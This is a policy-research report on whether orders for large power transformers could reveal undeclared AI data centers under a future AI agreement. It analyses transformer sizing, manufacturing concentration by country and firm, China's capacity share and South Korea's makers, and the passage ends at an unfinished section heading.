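# The Spread of High-Voltage Transformer Manufacturing and What It Means for Monitoring AI Data Centers

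## Why transformer orders might reveal a large AI data center

Large power transformers raise or lower the voltage of electricity on the high-voltage grid. Power plants use them to send electricity over long distances, and utilities use them to bring the voltage back down near the customer. The biggest artificial intelligence (AI) data centers draw so much power that they usually need several of their own.

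A large AI data center's need for high-voltage transformers suggests a way to find it. If governments one day agree to limit or inspect advanced AI development, they will worry about undeclared clusters, which are large groups of AI chips that their owners have not disclosed to an authority as required. An owner can put the chips in an unmarked building, but it is harder to buy five 170-ton transformers without the factory knowing. If only a few firms own such factories, an authority could ask them who is buying.

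However, makers in South Korea, India and Turkey are exporting more, and new plants are opening in Mexico and elsewhere. The more the argument for tracking transformer orders relies on there being few sellers, the more this change weakens it.

### What the machine does

The U.S. International Trade Commission's *Large Power Transformers from South Korea* (2024), a review of import duties, covers liquid-filled transformers with a top rating of 60 megavolt-amperes (MVA) or more. That is the usual threshold in US trade cases. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Large Power Transformers and the U.S. Electric Grid* (2014) uses a threshold of 100 MVA. MVA measures voltage multiplied by current, and for a data center the figure is close to the load served in megawatts (MW).

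Grids need transformers because sending the same power at a lower voltage takes a higher current, which requires more cable and loses more power on the way. US power plants generate at less than 35 kilovolts (kV), so they step the voltage up to between 69 and 765 kV for transmission. Substations at the other end step it down to between 15 and 34.5 kV for distribution. A data center is at the receiving end, so the grid transformers it needs are step-down units.

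The working part of a transformer is a steel core with two windings of paper-insulated copper around each limb, usually with the low-voltage winding on the inside. Makers cut the core from thin sheets of grain-oriented electrical steel, a specialised steel that carries a magnetic field easily. Alternating current in the first winding creates a fluctuating magnetic field in the core, which produces a voltage in the second winding, although no wire joins the two. The ratio of turns between the windings determines the output voltage. In the simplest arrangement, reducing 230 kV to 34.5 kV takes about 6.7 turns on the high-voltage side for every turn on the low-voltage side. Operators can correct the output voltage with a tap changer, a hand- or motor-driven device that adjusts the number of turns in use.

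More paper and pressboard insulate the windings from each other. The assembly sits in a steel tank of oil, which carries heat to radiators. Current enters and leaves through insulated terminals called bushings, which pass through the tank. A three-phase unit has three sets of windings and six bushings.

Heat also explains why a transformer often has three ratings. A label of 115/153/192 MVA means the unit can carry 115 MVA with no fans running, and 153 or 192 MVA as more cooling turns on. The 60 MVA threshold applies to the highest rating. A typical 300 MVA three-phase unit that steps 230 kV down to 115 kV weighs 170 tons and is 25 feet tall. A 750 MVA unit for the highest US transmission voltage weighs 410 tons.

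### Why makers build each one to order

A buyer first specifies the input and output voltages, the load at each stage of cooling, and the acceptable losses. The manufacturer's engineers then weigh the price of steel and copper against electrical losses, labor hours, the limits of their plant, and the limits imposed by tunnels and bridges on the way to the site. Copper and electrical steel account for more than half the cost of a unit, according to the U.S. Department of Energy, so small design changes matter commercially. Transformers built to different specifications are not interchangeable.

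The factory work is also slow. According to the U.S. International Trade Commission, workers typically wind the copper by hand, which can take weeks for some designs. They then dry the core and windings in a vapor chamber, soak the insulation in oil, and test the finished machine against simulated lightning strikes and short circuits. Dust can ruin an 800 kV unit. Before accepting a bid, customers audit the maker's production and check its certifications, a step known as qualification. They often also review the design and visit the plant.

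A transformer order leaves records that an ordinary commodity purchase does not. By the time a transformer ships, its maker has a specification, a bid, approved drawings, test results and a delivery plan for an extremely heavy load. The order also comes early, since design and production can take a year or more, not counting any wait for a place in the factory's schedule. An authority that learned of the order when the buyer placed it would have warning well before the data center's chips began running.

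The maker may still not know what the electricity is for. Most US buyers are electric utilities, though engineering and construction firms also buy for projects. Some large utilities have framework agreements with one to four makers, which reserve factory space and let the utility reorder similar units. A utility could well order a data center's transformer under one of these agreements, in its own name.

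### How large an order a data center would need

The literature on monitoring AI often uses the H100, a chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022, as a unit. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, estimate that 100,000 H100s draw roughly 130 MW. Other estimates differ mainly in what they include. Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026), in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, give about 70 MW for the chips alone and about 150 MW with servers and networking included. At 130 MW per 100,000, a 1,000 MW campus would hold about 770,000 H100s, or fewer of the newer chips that draw more power each.

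To size the transformers for that campus, one has to convert megawatts into megavolt-amperes. Megawatts measure the power that equipment actually consumes. Transformers must also carry current that does no useful work, and the ratio of useful power to the total is the power factor. With a power factor of 0.95:

1,000 MW ÷ 0.95 ≈ 1,053 MVA

Four 300 MVA transformers can carry 1,200 MVA, which is enough for the campus. But if one fails, the other three can carry only 900 MVA, and the campus has to shut down partially. Operators of very large data centers do not usually accept that risk. *Mitigating Data Centers Load Risks and Enabling Grid Support Functions* (2026) describes such sites as connecting to the high-voltage grid through "N + 1" transformers, meaning one more than the load requires. A fifth transformer brings the order to 1,500 MVA.

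An order of five matching 300 MVA transformers for one site would stand out in a single factory's order book but would be easy to miss in national totals, so an authority would want to see individual orders. US buyers took about 175,750 MVA of large power transformers in 2023, according to the U.S. International Trade Commission, so the order's 1,500 MVA would have been a little under 1 percent of that year's purchases. At the average value of that year's imports, it would have cost about $16 million.

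Estimating a load from a transformer order is less exact than estimating an order from a load. Five 300 MVA units could serve up to 1,140 MW with one in reserve, or 1,425 MW with none. The number of units also depends on the campus's layout. Campuses above 100 MW need several substations, line extensions or dedicated network upgrades, according to *Scalable Reference Electrical Architectures for Modern Data Centers* (2026). If the 1,000 MW campus had two substations of equal size, each with its own spare, it would need six units and 1,800 MVA. If the operator duplicated every power path, it would need eight units and 2,400 MVA. An authority can therefore use the size of an order to infer that a very large load is coming, and roughly how large, but not how many chips the campus will hold.

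At the same power factor, a data center that draws less than about 57 MW can run from a single transformer below the 60 MVA threshold. That is enough power for roughly 44,000 H100s, so one of that size could be built without any record of a large power transformer order.

### From supplier records to hidden clusters

The general idea of asking suppliers comes from *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a survey of how states could check each other's compliance with AI rules. The paper suggests that public statements and private disclosures by data center suppliers "could help reveal hidden AI data centers", because data centers contain many specialized components besides AI chips.

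They do not put much weight on supplier information. It is one of 15 mechanisms they class as supplementary, either because a mechanism is too limited to complete any part of verification or because a determined state could get around it. They place most of their hope in security features on chips, monitoring devices attached to chips, and human sources such as whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. However, they think that using supplier information would need no significant research.

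The paper's evidence on electrical equipment is indirect. Its passage on suppliers singles out no component other than chips. Elsewhere, the paper compares the resources that AI depends on and rates electricity as only somewhat specialized to large-scale AI, since almost everything uses it. It adds that large AI data centers often have dedicated substations or adjacent power plants, and that an owner could spread the chips out to make the load less concentrated. This report extends the paper's proposal from suppliers to transformer makers. The extension is reasonable because a dedicated substation needs transformers, but any error in it is this report's responsibility.

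Other proposals come close to this idea. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, suggest monitoring energy use and searching customs records for unusual movements of critical hardware, but note that an owner could defeat energy monitoring by placing the data center inside a power plant. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, relies on sales records for AI chips and on satellite images that show transmission lines. Monitoring transformer orders would combine these two approaches by using sales records to track a site's electrical equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sorted the measures in eight such proposals, including the one by Baker and colleagues. Their list of ways to find hidden capacity included satellites,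 power monitoring and whistleblower protection, but they had no category for power equipment orders.

Transformer orders would have some use as an extra source of evidence, even a weak one. The leading alternative is tracking the chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million AI chips remain unaccounted for, enough to fill the 1,000 MW campus above. Trying to hide a data center can also expose it in other ways. Baker and colleagues note that an owner who puts one underwater, out of sight of satellites, may have to hire one of the few companies that know how to build it, which would reveal the project to that company's staff. The same reasoning would apply to a buyer who avoids the familiar transformer makers, provided that there are also few unfamiliar ones.

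### The argument in four premises

Written out, the case for watching transformer orders needs four things to be true:

1. Large AI clusters need large power transformers.
2. Few firms make them.
3. An authority can make those firms report their orders.
4. The authority can connect a report to a particular data center.

If all four hold, a reporting regime has monitoring value, meaning that it improves an authority's chance of finding an undeclared cluster or its estimate of how much construction is under way. A reporting regime is a rule or agreement that obliges makers, importers or buyers to tell the authority about transformer orders.

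The first and last premises depend little on where factories are, so it makes sense to assume both when isolating the effect of new suppliers. The first, that a large AI data center needs large transformers, can fail because an owner could divide a cluster among sites of 5,000 H100s, which Scher and Thiergart estimate would draw only about 6 MW each. The owner could also generate power on site. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026) reports that developers plan to do this for roughly 30 percent of planned US data center capacity. The last premise, that an order can be connected to a data center, can fail because a report of an order may name only a utility. A large steady load may also belong to a smelter or a cryptocurrency mine, and Koopmanschap and Barten note that some mines in the United States draw up to 500 MW.

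The spread of manufacturing affects both the number of firms and the authority's power over them. Teague and colleagues describe a similar case with underwater data centers, which need pressure vessels. Only about 14 to 17 countries can design and build full-sized submarines, so the yards that could make these vessels are few and easy to watch. Much of that advantage would be lost if many yards learned to produce them in series. New transformer makers could have the same effect, but a rising number of factories is not enough to show this. A new plant owned by an existing maker adds capacity without adding another firm to ask. A new firm in a country that enforces the reporting regime adds one more report to collect. A new firm poses a harder problem if it has capacity for large orders and its country does not intend to take part.

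There is decent evidence that a government can get this kind of information from firms it has leverage over. For its 2024 review, the U.S. International Trade Commission collected questionnaires from ten US producers, which made the vast majority of US output, and four South Korean producers, which accounted for virtually all US imports from that country. The answers covered production, capacity, shipments and bids, and the published review redacts each company's confidential figures. The Korean firms had a reason to answer because the review would decide whether to keep a duty on Korean transformers. A firm that sells from one country outside an agreement to another would have no comparable reason to cooperate. The data also covered 2021 to 2023, which is too late to warn of a data center under construction.

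No government appears to require transformer makers to report their orders for the purpose of monitoring AI. This is tentative, because the verification literature is mostly about what future agreements could contain and is not a survey of existing national reporting rules.

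## How concentrated transformer manufacturing is, by country and by company

How concentrated the manufacturing of large power transformers is depends on whether one counts the countries they come from, the plants that build them, or the groups that own the plants. Each matters to a monitoring authority for a different reason. A country's government can order its plants to report, and its customs service sees transformers leave the country. A plant's drying ovens and test laboratory limit how large a transformer it can build and how many it can finish in a year. The group controls the order book, which the authority wants to read.

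Transformer production can spread to more countries while ownership stays where it was. Switzerland-based Hitachi Energy is the world's biggest transformer maker, according to S&P Global's *No peak demand in sight for booming power grid demand* (2026). In 2024, Hitachi announced a $1.5 billion expansion of its transformer factories in Germany, China, Vietnam, Australia, Brazil and the United States, according to the International Energy Agency (IEA) report *Building the Future Transmission Grid* (2025).

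National labels can mislead in other ways too. TradeInt's *China Export Data for Large Liquid Dielectric Transformers Under HS Code 850423* lists a Wuhan plant owned by Siemens Energy, a German group, among the exporters from China. In the U.S. International Trade Commission's 2024 review, the US producer Hyosung HICO took part alongside the Korean makers because one of them owns it, while Hitachi Energy's US company took part with the domestic producers.

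### Two ways to measure concentration

The simpler measure is the top-four share, which adds up the percentage shares of the four largest sellers. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) uses every seller. One squares each seller's percentage share and adds the results:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

The index is 10,000 for a single seller with 100 percent of the market and 10 × 10² = 1,000 for ten equal sellers. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized sellers that would produce the same concentration. Under the 2023 US merger guidelines, a market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

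Measured concentration can differ greatly depending on whether market shares are grouped by country or by owner. Suppose one group owns all the plants in four countries, each with 5 percent of the market. Counted by country, they contribute 4 × 5² = 100 points to the index. Counted by owner, they contribute 20² = 400. Conversely, if four independent firms of equal size share one country's 20 percent, the country contributes 400 points and the firms only 100. An index of countries can therefore be higher or lower than an index of firms.

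### Export shares by country

The U.S. International Trade Commission's review uses customs data to list exports by country. The shares below come from that review, and their squares are based on the unrounded shares.

| Exporter | 2021 exports ($ million) | 2023 exports ($ million) | 2021 share (%) | 2023 share (%) | 2021 share squared | 2023 share squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 892 | 1,787 | 21.2 | 26.1 | 448 | 679 |
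| South Korea | 284 | 683 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 45 | 99 |
| Turkey | 302 | 488 | 7.2 | 7.1 | 51 | 51 |
| Italy | 338 | 391 | 8.0 | 5.7 | 64 | 32 |
| Austria | 239 | 371 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 32 | 29 |
| Germany | 262 | 342 | 6.2 | 5.0 | 39 | 25 |
| Croatia | 208 | 310 | 4.9 | 4.5 | 24 | 20 |
| Mexico | 234 | 286 | 5.6 | 4.2 | 31 | 17 |
| Netherlands | 121 | 251 | 2.9 | 3.7 | 8 | 13 |
| Brazil | 118 | 216 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 8 | 10 |
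| Slovenia | 121 | 207 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 8 | 9 |
| United States | 22 | 27 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| All others | 1,073 | 1,497 | 25.5 | 21.8 | not known | not known |
| Total | 4,217 | 6,856 | 100 | 100 | 759 | 986 |

The HHI calculated from the named countries rose from 759 in 2021 to 905 in 2022 and 986 in 2023. Including the unnamed exporters would raise the 2023 figure by at most 65 points, assuming none of them sold more than Slovenia did that year. China, South Korea, Turkey and Italy were the four largest exporters in both 2021 and 2023, and their combined share rose from 43.1 to 48.8 percent.

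Exports were never very concentrated by country. The 2021 figure is equivalent to about 13 equal-sized exporters and the 2023 figure to about 10. But concentration rose over those two years, which we would not expect if manufacturing were simply spreading to new places.

The increase came from China, whose squared share rose by 231 points, slightly more than the whole index did. South Korea added another 54 points, but the shrinking shares of Italy, Germany and Mexico offset that. The market was less concentrated for buyers who would not or could not buy from China. Recalculated without China, the index is about 500 for 2021 and 560 for 2023.

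The countries in the news as new suppliers did not gain export share; Turkey's was flat and Mexico's fell. India is not listed by name, so its exports in 2023 were presumably below Slovenia's $207 million. The same review states that production of large power transformers has shifted to China, Turkey and Mexico, but the export figures support this only for China. The claim may still be right, since plants can produce for domestic buyers. The review's only example is a factory in Changzhou, China, that makes cast resin transformers, which contain no liquid and so fall outside the review's own definition.

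A country can add a lot of new supply even when its share of exports stays flat. The total value of exports rose 63 percent, and Turkey's rose 61 percent, or $186 million. That increase equals about 11 orders like the $16 million one for the 1,000 MW campus. An owner trying to hide a cluster needs only one such order, so this growth matters to an authority.

Some of the growth in trade value came from higher prices. Christoffersen (2025), in *Quantifying global power transformer demand and supply amid accelerated grid modernization*, found that the average price of imported units rose 41 percent between 2020 and the second quarter of 2024. The number of transformers traded internationally must therefore have grown much more slowly than their value.

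The European Union can also make rules, and its members include Italy, Austria, Germany, Croatia, the Netherlands and Slovenia. Together these six had 27.3 percent of exports in 2023, slightly more than China, though down from 30.6 percent in 2021. Treating them as a single exporter raises the 2023 index from 986 to about 1,600. A reporting regime that covered the EU would reach more of the export trade than the separate national shares suggest. It would also cover a region that specialises in the relevant product. CWIEME Berlin, an industry trade fair, describes Europe as a strong base for high-value large power transformers, with heavy exports to North America and the Middle East.

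### Why export shares are only a rough guide

The export shares almost certainly describe complete transformers, which makes them more useful here than the table's label, "transformers and parts", implies. The commission gives two customs headings as its source: 8504.23, for liquid-filled transformers above 10 MVA, and 8504.90, for parts. Its total of $6.86 billion is too small to include both. World trade in parts alone came to $14.3 billion in 2023, according to OEC's *Electric transformers, static converters (e.g. rectifiers) and inductors*, a page of trade statistics. Trade in whole transformers above 10 MVA came to $6.56 billion, which is close to the commission's total. Another table in the review puts South Korea's exports under both headings at $1,029 million, compared with $683 million in this one.

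Trade figures for the largest class of transformers start at 10 MVA, while a large power transformer starts at 60 MVA. This matters because the leading countries change with size. In the next class down, from 0.65 to 10 MVA, Mexico was the top exporter in 2023, with $612 million, according to OEC's *850422 (Harmonized System 1992 for 6-digit)*. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Power Surge* (2025) reports that China supplies over half of US imports of low-voltage transformers. Above 10 MVA, however, the IEA names Mexico, Europe and South Korea as the main sources of US imports. The share of trade between 10 and 60 MVA probably varies by country too. In South Korea it may be small, since units of 60 MVA or more made up 82 percent of the capacity that makers built on their large-transformer equipment in 2023.

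Databases also differ on individual countries. OEC's *850423 (Harmonized System 1992 for 6-digit)* gives Mexico $493 million of exports above 10 MVA in 2023, compared with the commission's $286 million. The higher figure would be about 7.5 percent of world exports, which would put Mexico ahead of Turkey. Mexico's apparent loss of share may therefore come from the way one database records its trade, and is too uncertain to support an argument. OEC's figure for China, $1.55 billion, gives a share of about 24 percent, so China's lead does not depend on the database.

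The IEA gives similar shares, which look sound. It attributes a quarter of world trade in 2023 to China, and half to China, South Korea, Turkey and Italy together. But its total of $13.5 billion is about twice the other two estimates and looks too high. China's quarter would be $3.4 billion, while the scale on the IEA's own chart of leading exporters stops at $2 billion. The total may count each sale twice, once as an export and once as an import.

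Export value is also a poor measure of capacity because prices differ between countries and have risen quickly, and the mix of products changes from year to year. Asia Business Daily, a South Korean newspaper, reported in 2025 that the value of the country's large transformer exports had grown by more than 30 percent while their weight had grown by only about 4 percent. An authority that used export value to estimate growth in capacity would have greatly overestimated it.

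The most serious limit of export data is that they omit domestic sales. Christoffersen estimates that international trade met only about 13 percent of world demand in 2023, and plants in the buyer's own country supplied the rest. Export shares are relevant to an owner who wants to import transformers without attracting attention, but an undeclared cluster in a country with its own manufacturers might not need imports.

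The choice of foreign suppliers varies by region. Latin America gets nearly two-thirds of its imported power transformers from China, according to the IEA. That share alone would give the region's imports an HHI above 4,000, four times the world figure. Transformers entering Latin America would be fairly easy to monitor if China took part in a reporting regime, but most would arrive unreported if it didn't.

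### Exports in 2024 and 2025

The two leading exporters have continued to grow. South Korea exported $946 million of transformers above 10 MVA in 2024 and $1.04 billion in the first ten months of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily. At that pace the 2025 total would be about $1.25 billion, more than four times the 2021 figure.

China exported 64.6 billion yuan ($9.29 billion) of transformers in 2025, nearly 36 percent more than in 2024, according to People's Daily's *Why Chinese transformers are in high demand globally* (2026). That total covers every size, but most of the units must be small, because the average exported unit sold for about 205,000 yuan ($29,000), whereas a 300 MVA unit costs around $3 million at 2023 US import values. Some Chinese makers have data center orders that run through 2027, according to the same article.

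TradeInt, which sells shipment data, puts China's exports of large transformers at $5.5 billion in 2025. That would be three times the 2023 level and well over half of China's transformer exports of all sizes. Such a jump is possible in a severe shortage, but the figure needs confirmation from official customs data. If it is right, China would hold about 40 percent of world exports above 10 MVA even if those exports had doubled since 2023, and would contribute 1,600 points to the HHI by itself. Without a reliable world total for 2025, we can say only that the HHI has probably not fallen.

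### China's share of world capacity

Several publications say China has about 60 percent of the world's transformer manufacturing capacity. *Role as transformer producer enhanced* (Zheng 2026), a China Daily article, attributes the figure to the IEA. If the figure is right, a reporting regime without China would miss most of the industry.

The IEA's report on transmission supply chains does not support this claim, because neither its equipment chapter nor its executive summary estimates China's share of transformer capacity. The closest figures in the report are China's shares of world trade (a quarter) and of grain-oriented electrical steel production (a third). The announcement of a later study, IEA's *Strengthening supply chains can improve resilience and reduce economic security risks* (2026), describes China as by far the largest manufacturer of a group of energy technologies, but the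 ones it names are electric cars, batteries and renewable power equipment.

Other versions of the claim trace back to China's own industry, so they are not independent estimates. CGTN (2026), a Chinese state broadcaster, attributes the 60 percent figure to Cai Yiqing, an official of the China Electricity Council. Xinhua's *China's transformer output exceeds 300b yuan in 2025* (2026) cites industry association estimates of "more than half". REN21, an international renewable energy network, also gives 60 percent in *China's Share of Global Manufacturing in Selected Energy Technologies, as of 2025* (2026), but the only source it lists on transformers is the People's Daily article.

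Christoffersen, an analyst at the research company Rystad Energy, estimates that China has about 30 percent of the world's capacity, about half the share in the estimate above. The figure comes from a review of 324 plants that build transformers above 10 MVA, based on shipping records, public tenders, manufacturing licences, buyers' lists of approved makers, and satellite images of factories. In that review, Asia has nearly 60 percent of the capacity, and half of Asia's capacity is in China.

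Both figures could be right if they cover different products. China's transformer industry has about 3,000 companies, according to CGTN, whereas Christoffersen found only 196 makers of units above 10 MVA worldwide. A national industry total would include many small transformers for local distribution, and China may well have 60 percent of that broader category.

For large power transformers, 30 percent is the better estimate of China's share, though it is rough. Christoffersen acknowledges that the model may overestimate what plants can produce. The study describes an addition of some 60,000 MVA in Asia as a 2 percent increase, which implies about 3 million MVA of capacity there and 5 million worldwide. World demand in 2025 was less than 2.7 million MVA, yet buyers were still waiting years for delivery. If the model overstates every country's capacity by a similar proportion, China's share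 would change little, but if it overstates Chinese plants more than others, the true share is below 30 percent. The study also puts 2025 demand at 2.6 million units, which is probably a misprint. It would make the average unit about 1 MVA, though the study excludes anything below 10 MVA, and the U.S. International Trade Commission quotes an estimate of only 12,500 power transformers for 2020.

Most of that capacity serves buyers in the region. Even counting transformers of all sizes, China's exports in 2025 were worth only about a fifth of its industry's output, based on figures from People's Daily and Xinhua. An authority can therefore infer little from a Chinese plant's capacity about how much a foreign buyer could get from it, unless the plant has room for more orders or would prioritize export customers over domestic ones.

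### Shares by company

Company shares of the world market for transformers of 60 MVA or more do not seem to be public. S&P Global calls Hitachi Energy the largest transformer maker but gives no percentage. MarketsandMarkets, a firm that sells market forecasts, estimates in *Top Companies in Distribution Transformer Industry* that five companies, including Hitachi Energy and Siemens Energy, hold 20 to 30 percent of the market for distribution transformers, which are smaller. Korean companies together hold roughly 25 percent of the US transformer market, according to Transformers Magazine (2026), which gives no breakdown by size or firm.

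Order backlogs give a rough idea of manufacturers' relative size, and they suggest that a few groups are much larger than the rest. According to the IEA, Hitachi Energy's backlog was more than $30 billion in 2024, compared with just over $10 billion for HD Hyundai Electric and Hyosung Heavy Industries of South Korea combined, and $2 billion for Končar of Croatia. These companies also sell other electrical equipment, so their backlogs don't measure their shares of the transformer market.

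In countries with few makers, the number of firms sets a useful minimum for the HHI. The U.S. International Trade Commission identified four makers of large power transformers in South Korea. Four firms of equal size would have an HHI of 2,500, and any difference in size would raise it. Korean production is therefore highly concentrated, even though South Korea had only a tenth of world exports. A government authority with access to each firm's confidential output could calculate the exact HHI, but an outside researcher cannot.

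The best worldwide evidence is a count of firms. The 196 makers in Christoffersen's count run 324 plants in 51 countries, and around 130 companies can build units above 100 MVA. These counts reveal little about concentration because they leave out the firms' sizes. If 130 firms were equal in size, their HHI would be 77, but if one held 30 percent of the market and the others split the rest equally, it would be about 940. Still, an authority would have to cover the order books of all 130 or so companies to leave no gap, which is more than a "few".

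Fewer companies make larger transformers, and only about a quarter of the 130 build units above 1,000 MVA. The 300 MVA units for the 1,000 MW campus fall between the two thresholds, so roughly 30 to 130 companies can make them. An authority could handle reports from that many companies if every government involved cooperated. Without that cooperation, a buyer would have a fairly long list of makers to try.

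The IEA reports that in many cases only one supplier is available to transformer buyers. Buyers used to choose among several suppliers on price and quality, but the IEA says they now compete for production slots, which are reserved places in a factory's schedule.

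## South Korea: an established exporter that is growing again

South Korea's exports of large transformers grew by 140 percent in value between 2021 and 2023, faster than those of any other leading exporter. This growth may make transformer orders harder to monitor, depending on whether the makers are new firms and whether an established group controls them. The makers matter less if they cannot build the 300 MVA units that a 1,000 MW campus needs, or do not export them.

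The Korean makers are independent, have experience with very large transformers, and rely on exports. But they were already established, and they produced far more in 2011 than in 2023.

### Output is recovering from a long slump

The U.S. International Trade Commission collected figures from Korean makers for its original investigation of their prices and for two later reviews. The figures below cover transformers of 60 MVA or more.

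| | 2011 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported capacity (MVA) | 186,636 | 84,306 | 77,998 | 90,858 |
| Output (MVA) | 136,886 | 55,735 | 59,757 | 80,627 |
| Output as a share of capacity (%) | 73.3 | 66.1 | 76.6 | 88.7 |

Output fell by 59 percent between 2011 and 2021, then rose by 45 percent by 2023, recovering less than a third of the loss. The decline may have been steeper than the table shows, because only two makers supplied the 2011 figures and four supplied the later ones.

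The fall in capacity is harder to interpret because the commission changed its definition. For 2011, makers reported what they could reasonably expect their plants to produce under normal operating conditions. For 2023, they reported what the plants could produce with their existing workers and materials, without adding shifts, and counted only the share of capacity used for large units. The commission also collected a broader 2023 figure of 129,400 MVA, which assumes makers could hire more workers and includes smaller transformers built on the same equipment. That is still well below the 2011 figure of 186,636 MVA, so the new definition probably explains only part of the drop.

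Korean makers also told the commission that they reported less capacity than in the previous review because of fewer workers, late materials, longer build times, and a 2018 law that limits factory employees to 52 hours a week. HD Hyundai Electric uses build time to calculate its capacity, so slower work reduces the figure even if the factory stays the same. The commission could not link the company's lower figure directly to any change in its machinery or buildings.

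Some of the lost capacity was therefore still in place, and makers could restore it by hiring. Reported capacity rose by only 8 percent from 2021 to 2023, so most of the extra output came from fuller use of existing plants. An authority that looked only for new factories would have missed that increase. The makers' spare capacity for large transformers fell from 28,571 MVA in 2021 to 10,231 MVA in 2023. That was still enough for almost seven orders of 1,500 MVA, the size of the order for the 1,000 MW campus.

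This growth looks like the recovery of an old industry rather than a spread of manufacturing to new makers. The same four firms accounted for all known Korean production in 2016 and still made up the industry in 2023. The two smaller firms, LS Electric and Iljin Electric, may now matter more to foreign buyers than they did in 2011, when two firms accounted for virtually all US imports of large power transformers from South Korea.

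### Four makers with separate order books

The two larger firms are HD Hyundai Electric and Hyosung Heavy Industries. None of the established multinational groups, such as Hitachi Energy or Siemens Energy, controls the order books of any of the four suppliers. Hyosung Heavy Industries, for example, is an affiliate of the Korean company Hyosung, according to Asia Business Daily. An authority would have to get reports from all four companies or persuade the South Korean government to collect them.

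Korean makers can build the transformers that a large campus needs. When the U.S. International Trade Commission asked eight US buyers about the availability of units above 499 MVA, four rated American makers worse than Korean ones and one rated them better. Hyosung has supplied nearly half of the transformers for 765 kV, the US grid's highest voltage, according to *Hyosung Heavy Industries secures $277 mil. in US Big Tech orders* (Lee, 2026). However, most Korean output from 2021 to 2023 was transformers below 300 MVA, whereas larger units made up most of the output in the commission's previous review.

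Hyosung has the largest order book of the four. It reached 18.9 trillion won (about $13.5 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, up 71 percent in a year, according to 설 (2026), in *효성중공업, 3분기 영업익 2435억원⋯전년 대비 10.8%↑*. HD Hyundai Electric's order book was $8.84 billion, up 27 percent, according to 이 (2026), in *HD현대일렉트릭 3분기 매출 역대 최대에도 수주는 두 자릿수 감소*. Together the two had about $22 billion of unfilled orders, roughly twice the IEA's figure for 2024, though both totals include other electrical equipment. HD Hyundai Electric's new orders in the quarter were 19 percent lower than a year earlier, which the company attributed to unusually heavy ordering in the first half of the year.

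LS Electric had 1.9 trillion won of unfilled power transformer orders in the third quarter of 2025, according to Financial News. *Power equipment makers race to expand US capacity amid AI boom* (Lee, 2026) reports that LS Electric's sales of extra-high-voltage transformers have since more than doubled. Less is public about Iljin. In November 2023 it won an order worth about $333 million from a US energy company, its largest since it was founded in 1968. Iljin expected the order to keep its transformer factory full until 2026.

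The smaller firms have announced the clearest expansions of transformer production in South Korea. LS Electric has been adding a second production building at its transformer plant in Busan. Iljin announced a $49 million expansion in Hongseong in 2023 and planned to raise the value of its annual transformer deliveries from 260 billion won to 433 billion won by 2026, though part of that increase could come from higher prices. Of the two larger firms, HD Hyundai Electric opened an automated factory in 2020, partly to cope with labor constraints. Hyosung's new plant in Changwon, due in 2026, will make switchgear, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hyosung Heavy Industries Hits New High*. Both larger firms are also expanding their transformer plants in the United States.

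South Korea exported most of the large power transformers it shipped in each year from 2021 to 2023, and almost all of the recent export growth came from sales to the United States. Customs data that include parts show exports to the United States rising by $165 million between 2021 and 2023. Exports to all other countries combined rose by $8 million, as sales to Saudi Arabia grew and sales to China fell.

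North America also accounted for more than half of later order backlogs at Hyosung and HD Hyundai Electric. Its share of Hyosung's backlog was 57 percent in the second quarter of 2026, up from 44 percent a year earlier, according to Money Today (2026). Its share of HD Hyundai Electric's was 66 percent in the third quarter of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *HD Hyundai Electric on Track, Profitability Leveling Up*. The U.S. International Trade Commission found that HD Hyundai Electric had also moved production slots for 2025 and 2026 from other markets to US customers.

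A buyer elsewhere may therefore find it no easier to get a Korean transformer than before the recovery. Money Today reports that the usual wait for power equipment is two to three years, and Hyosung has already taken orders for 765 kV equipment for delivery in 2031. Korean manufacturers do still sell to other markets. HD Hyundai Electric's European orders reached $164 million in the third quarter of 2025, more than double the figure a year earlier, and Hyosung has won orders in the United Kingdom, Sweden and Norway, according to Asia Business Daily's *Hyosung Heavy Industries Secures 230 Billion KRW Orders in Europe*.

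### The US duty on Korean transformers

The United States has imposed an anti-dumping duty on large power transformers from South Korea since August 2012. Dumping means selling a product abroad for less than its "normal value", which is usually its price in the exporter's home market. The US Department of Commerce calculates how far each maker's US prices fell below that value over a past 12-month period. Importers pay a deposit at the latest rate when a transformer enters the country, and a later review determines what they owe.

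The rates differ greatly by maker. For sales from August 2022 through July 2023, the department set a rate of zero for HD Hyundai Electric and 16.87 percent for Iljin, according to PolicyRisk's *Korea transformers dumped cheap, face US duty smackdown* (2025), an automated summary of the official notice. On a $3 million transformer, Iljin's rate comes to about $506,000. Makers without a rate of their own face 22 percent.

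In its review of the following 12 months, the department examined HD Hyundai Electric and Iljin and, in February 2026, preliminarily found no dumping. It proposed rates of 16.87 percent for LS Electric and 4.32 percent for Hyosung, according to PolicyRisk's *Large Power Transformers From the Republic of Korea* (2026). In its final results that August, however, the U.S. Department of Commerce (2026) found that Korean transformers had sold below normal value during the period.

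The duty itself will probably last until at least 2029, when the next five-year review is due. In 2024 the U.S. International Trade Commission concluded that ending it would probably harm US producers again. Canada and Argentina also impose anti-dumping duties on Korean transformers.

The US duty can explain at most part of the industry's decline after 2011. Korean makers exported 47,688 MVA to the United States in 2011, and their total output fell by 81,151 MVA over the next ten years. Losing every US sale would account for less than 60 percent of that fall. The duty has not shut Korean makers out of the US market, either. Of the 17 US buyers that answered the commission's questions in 2024, ten had bought Korean units or approved a Korean maker to bid.

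The duty helps monitoring because it leads the US government to examine Korean makers' sales regularly. But the final results of August 2026 covered sales through July 2024, and a reporting regime would need the information when the buyer places the order.

### What Korean makers disclose about data center orders

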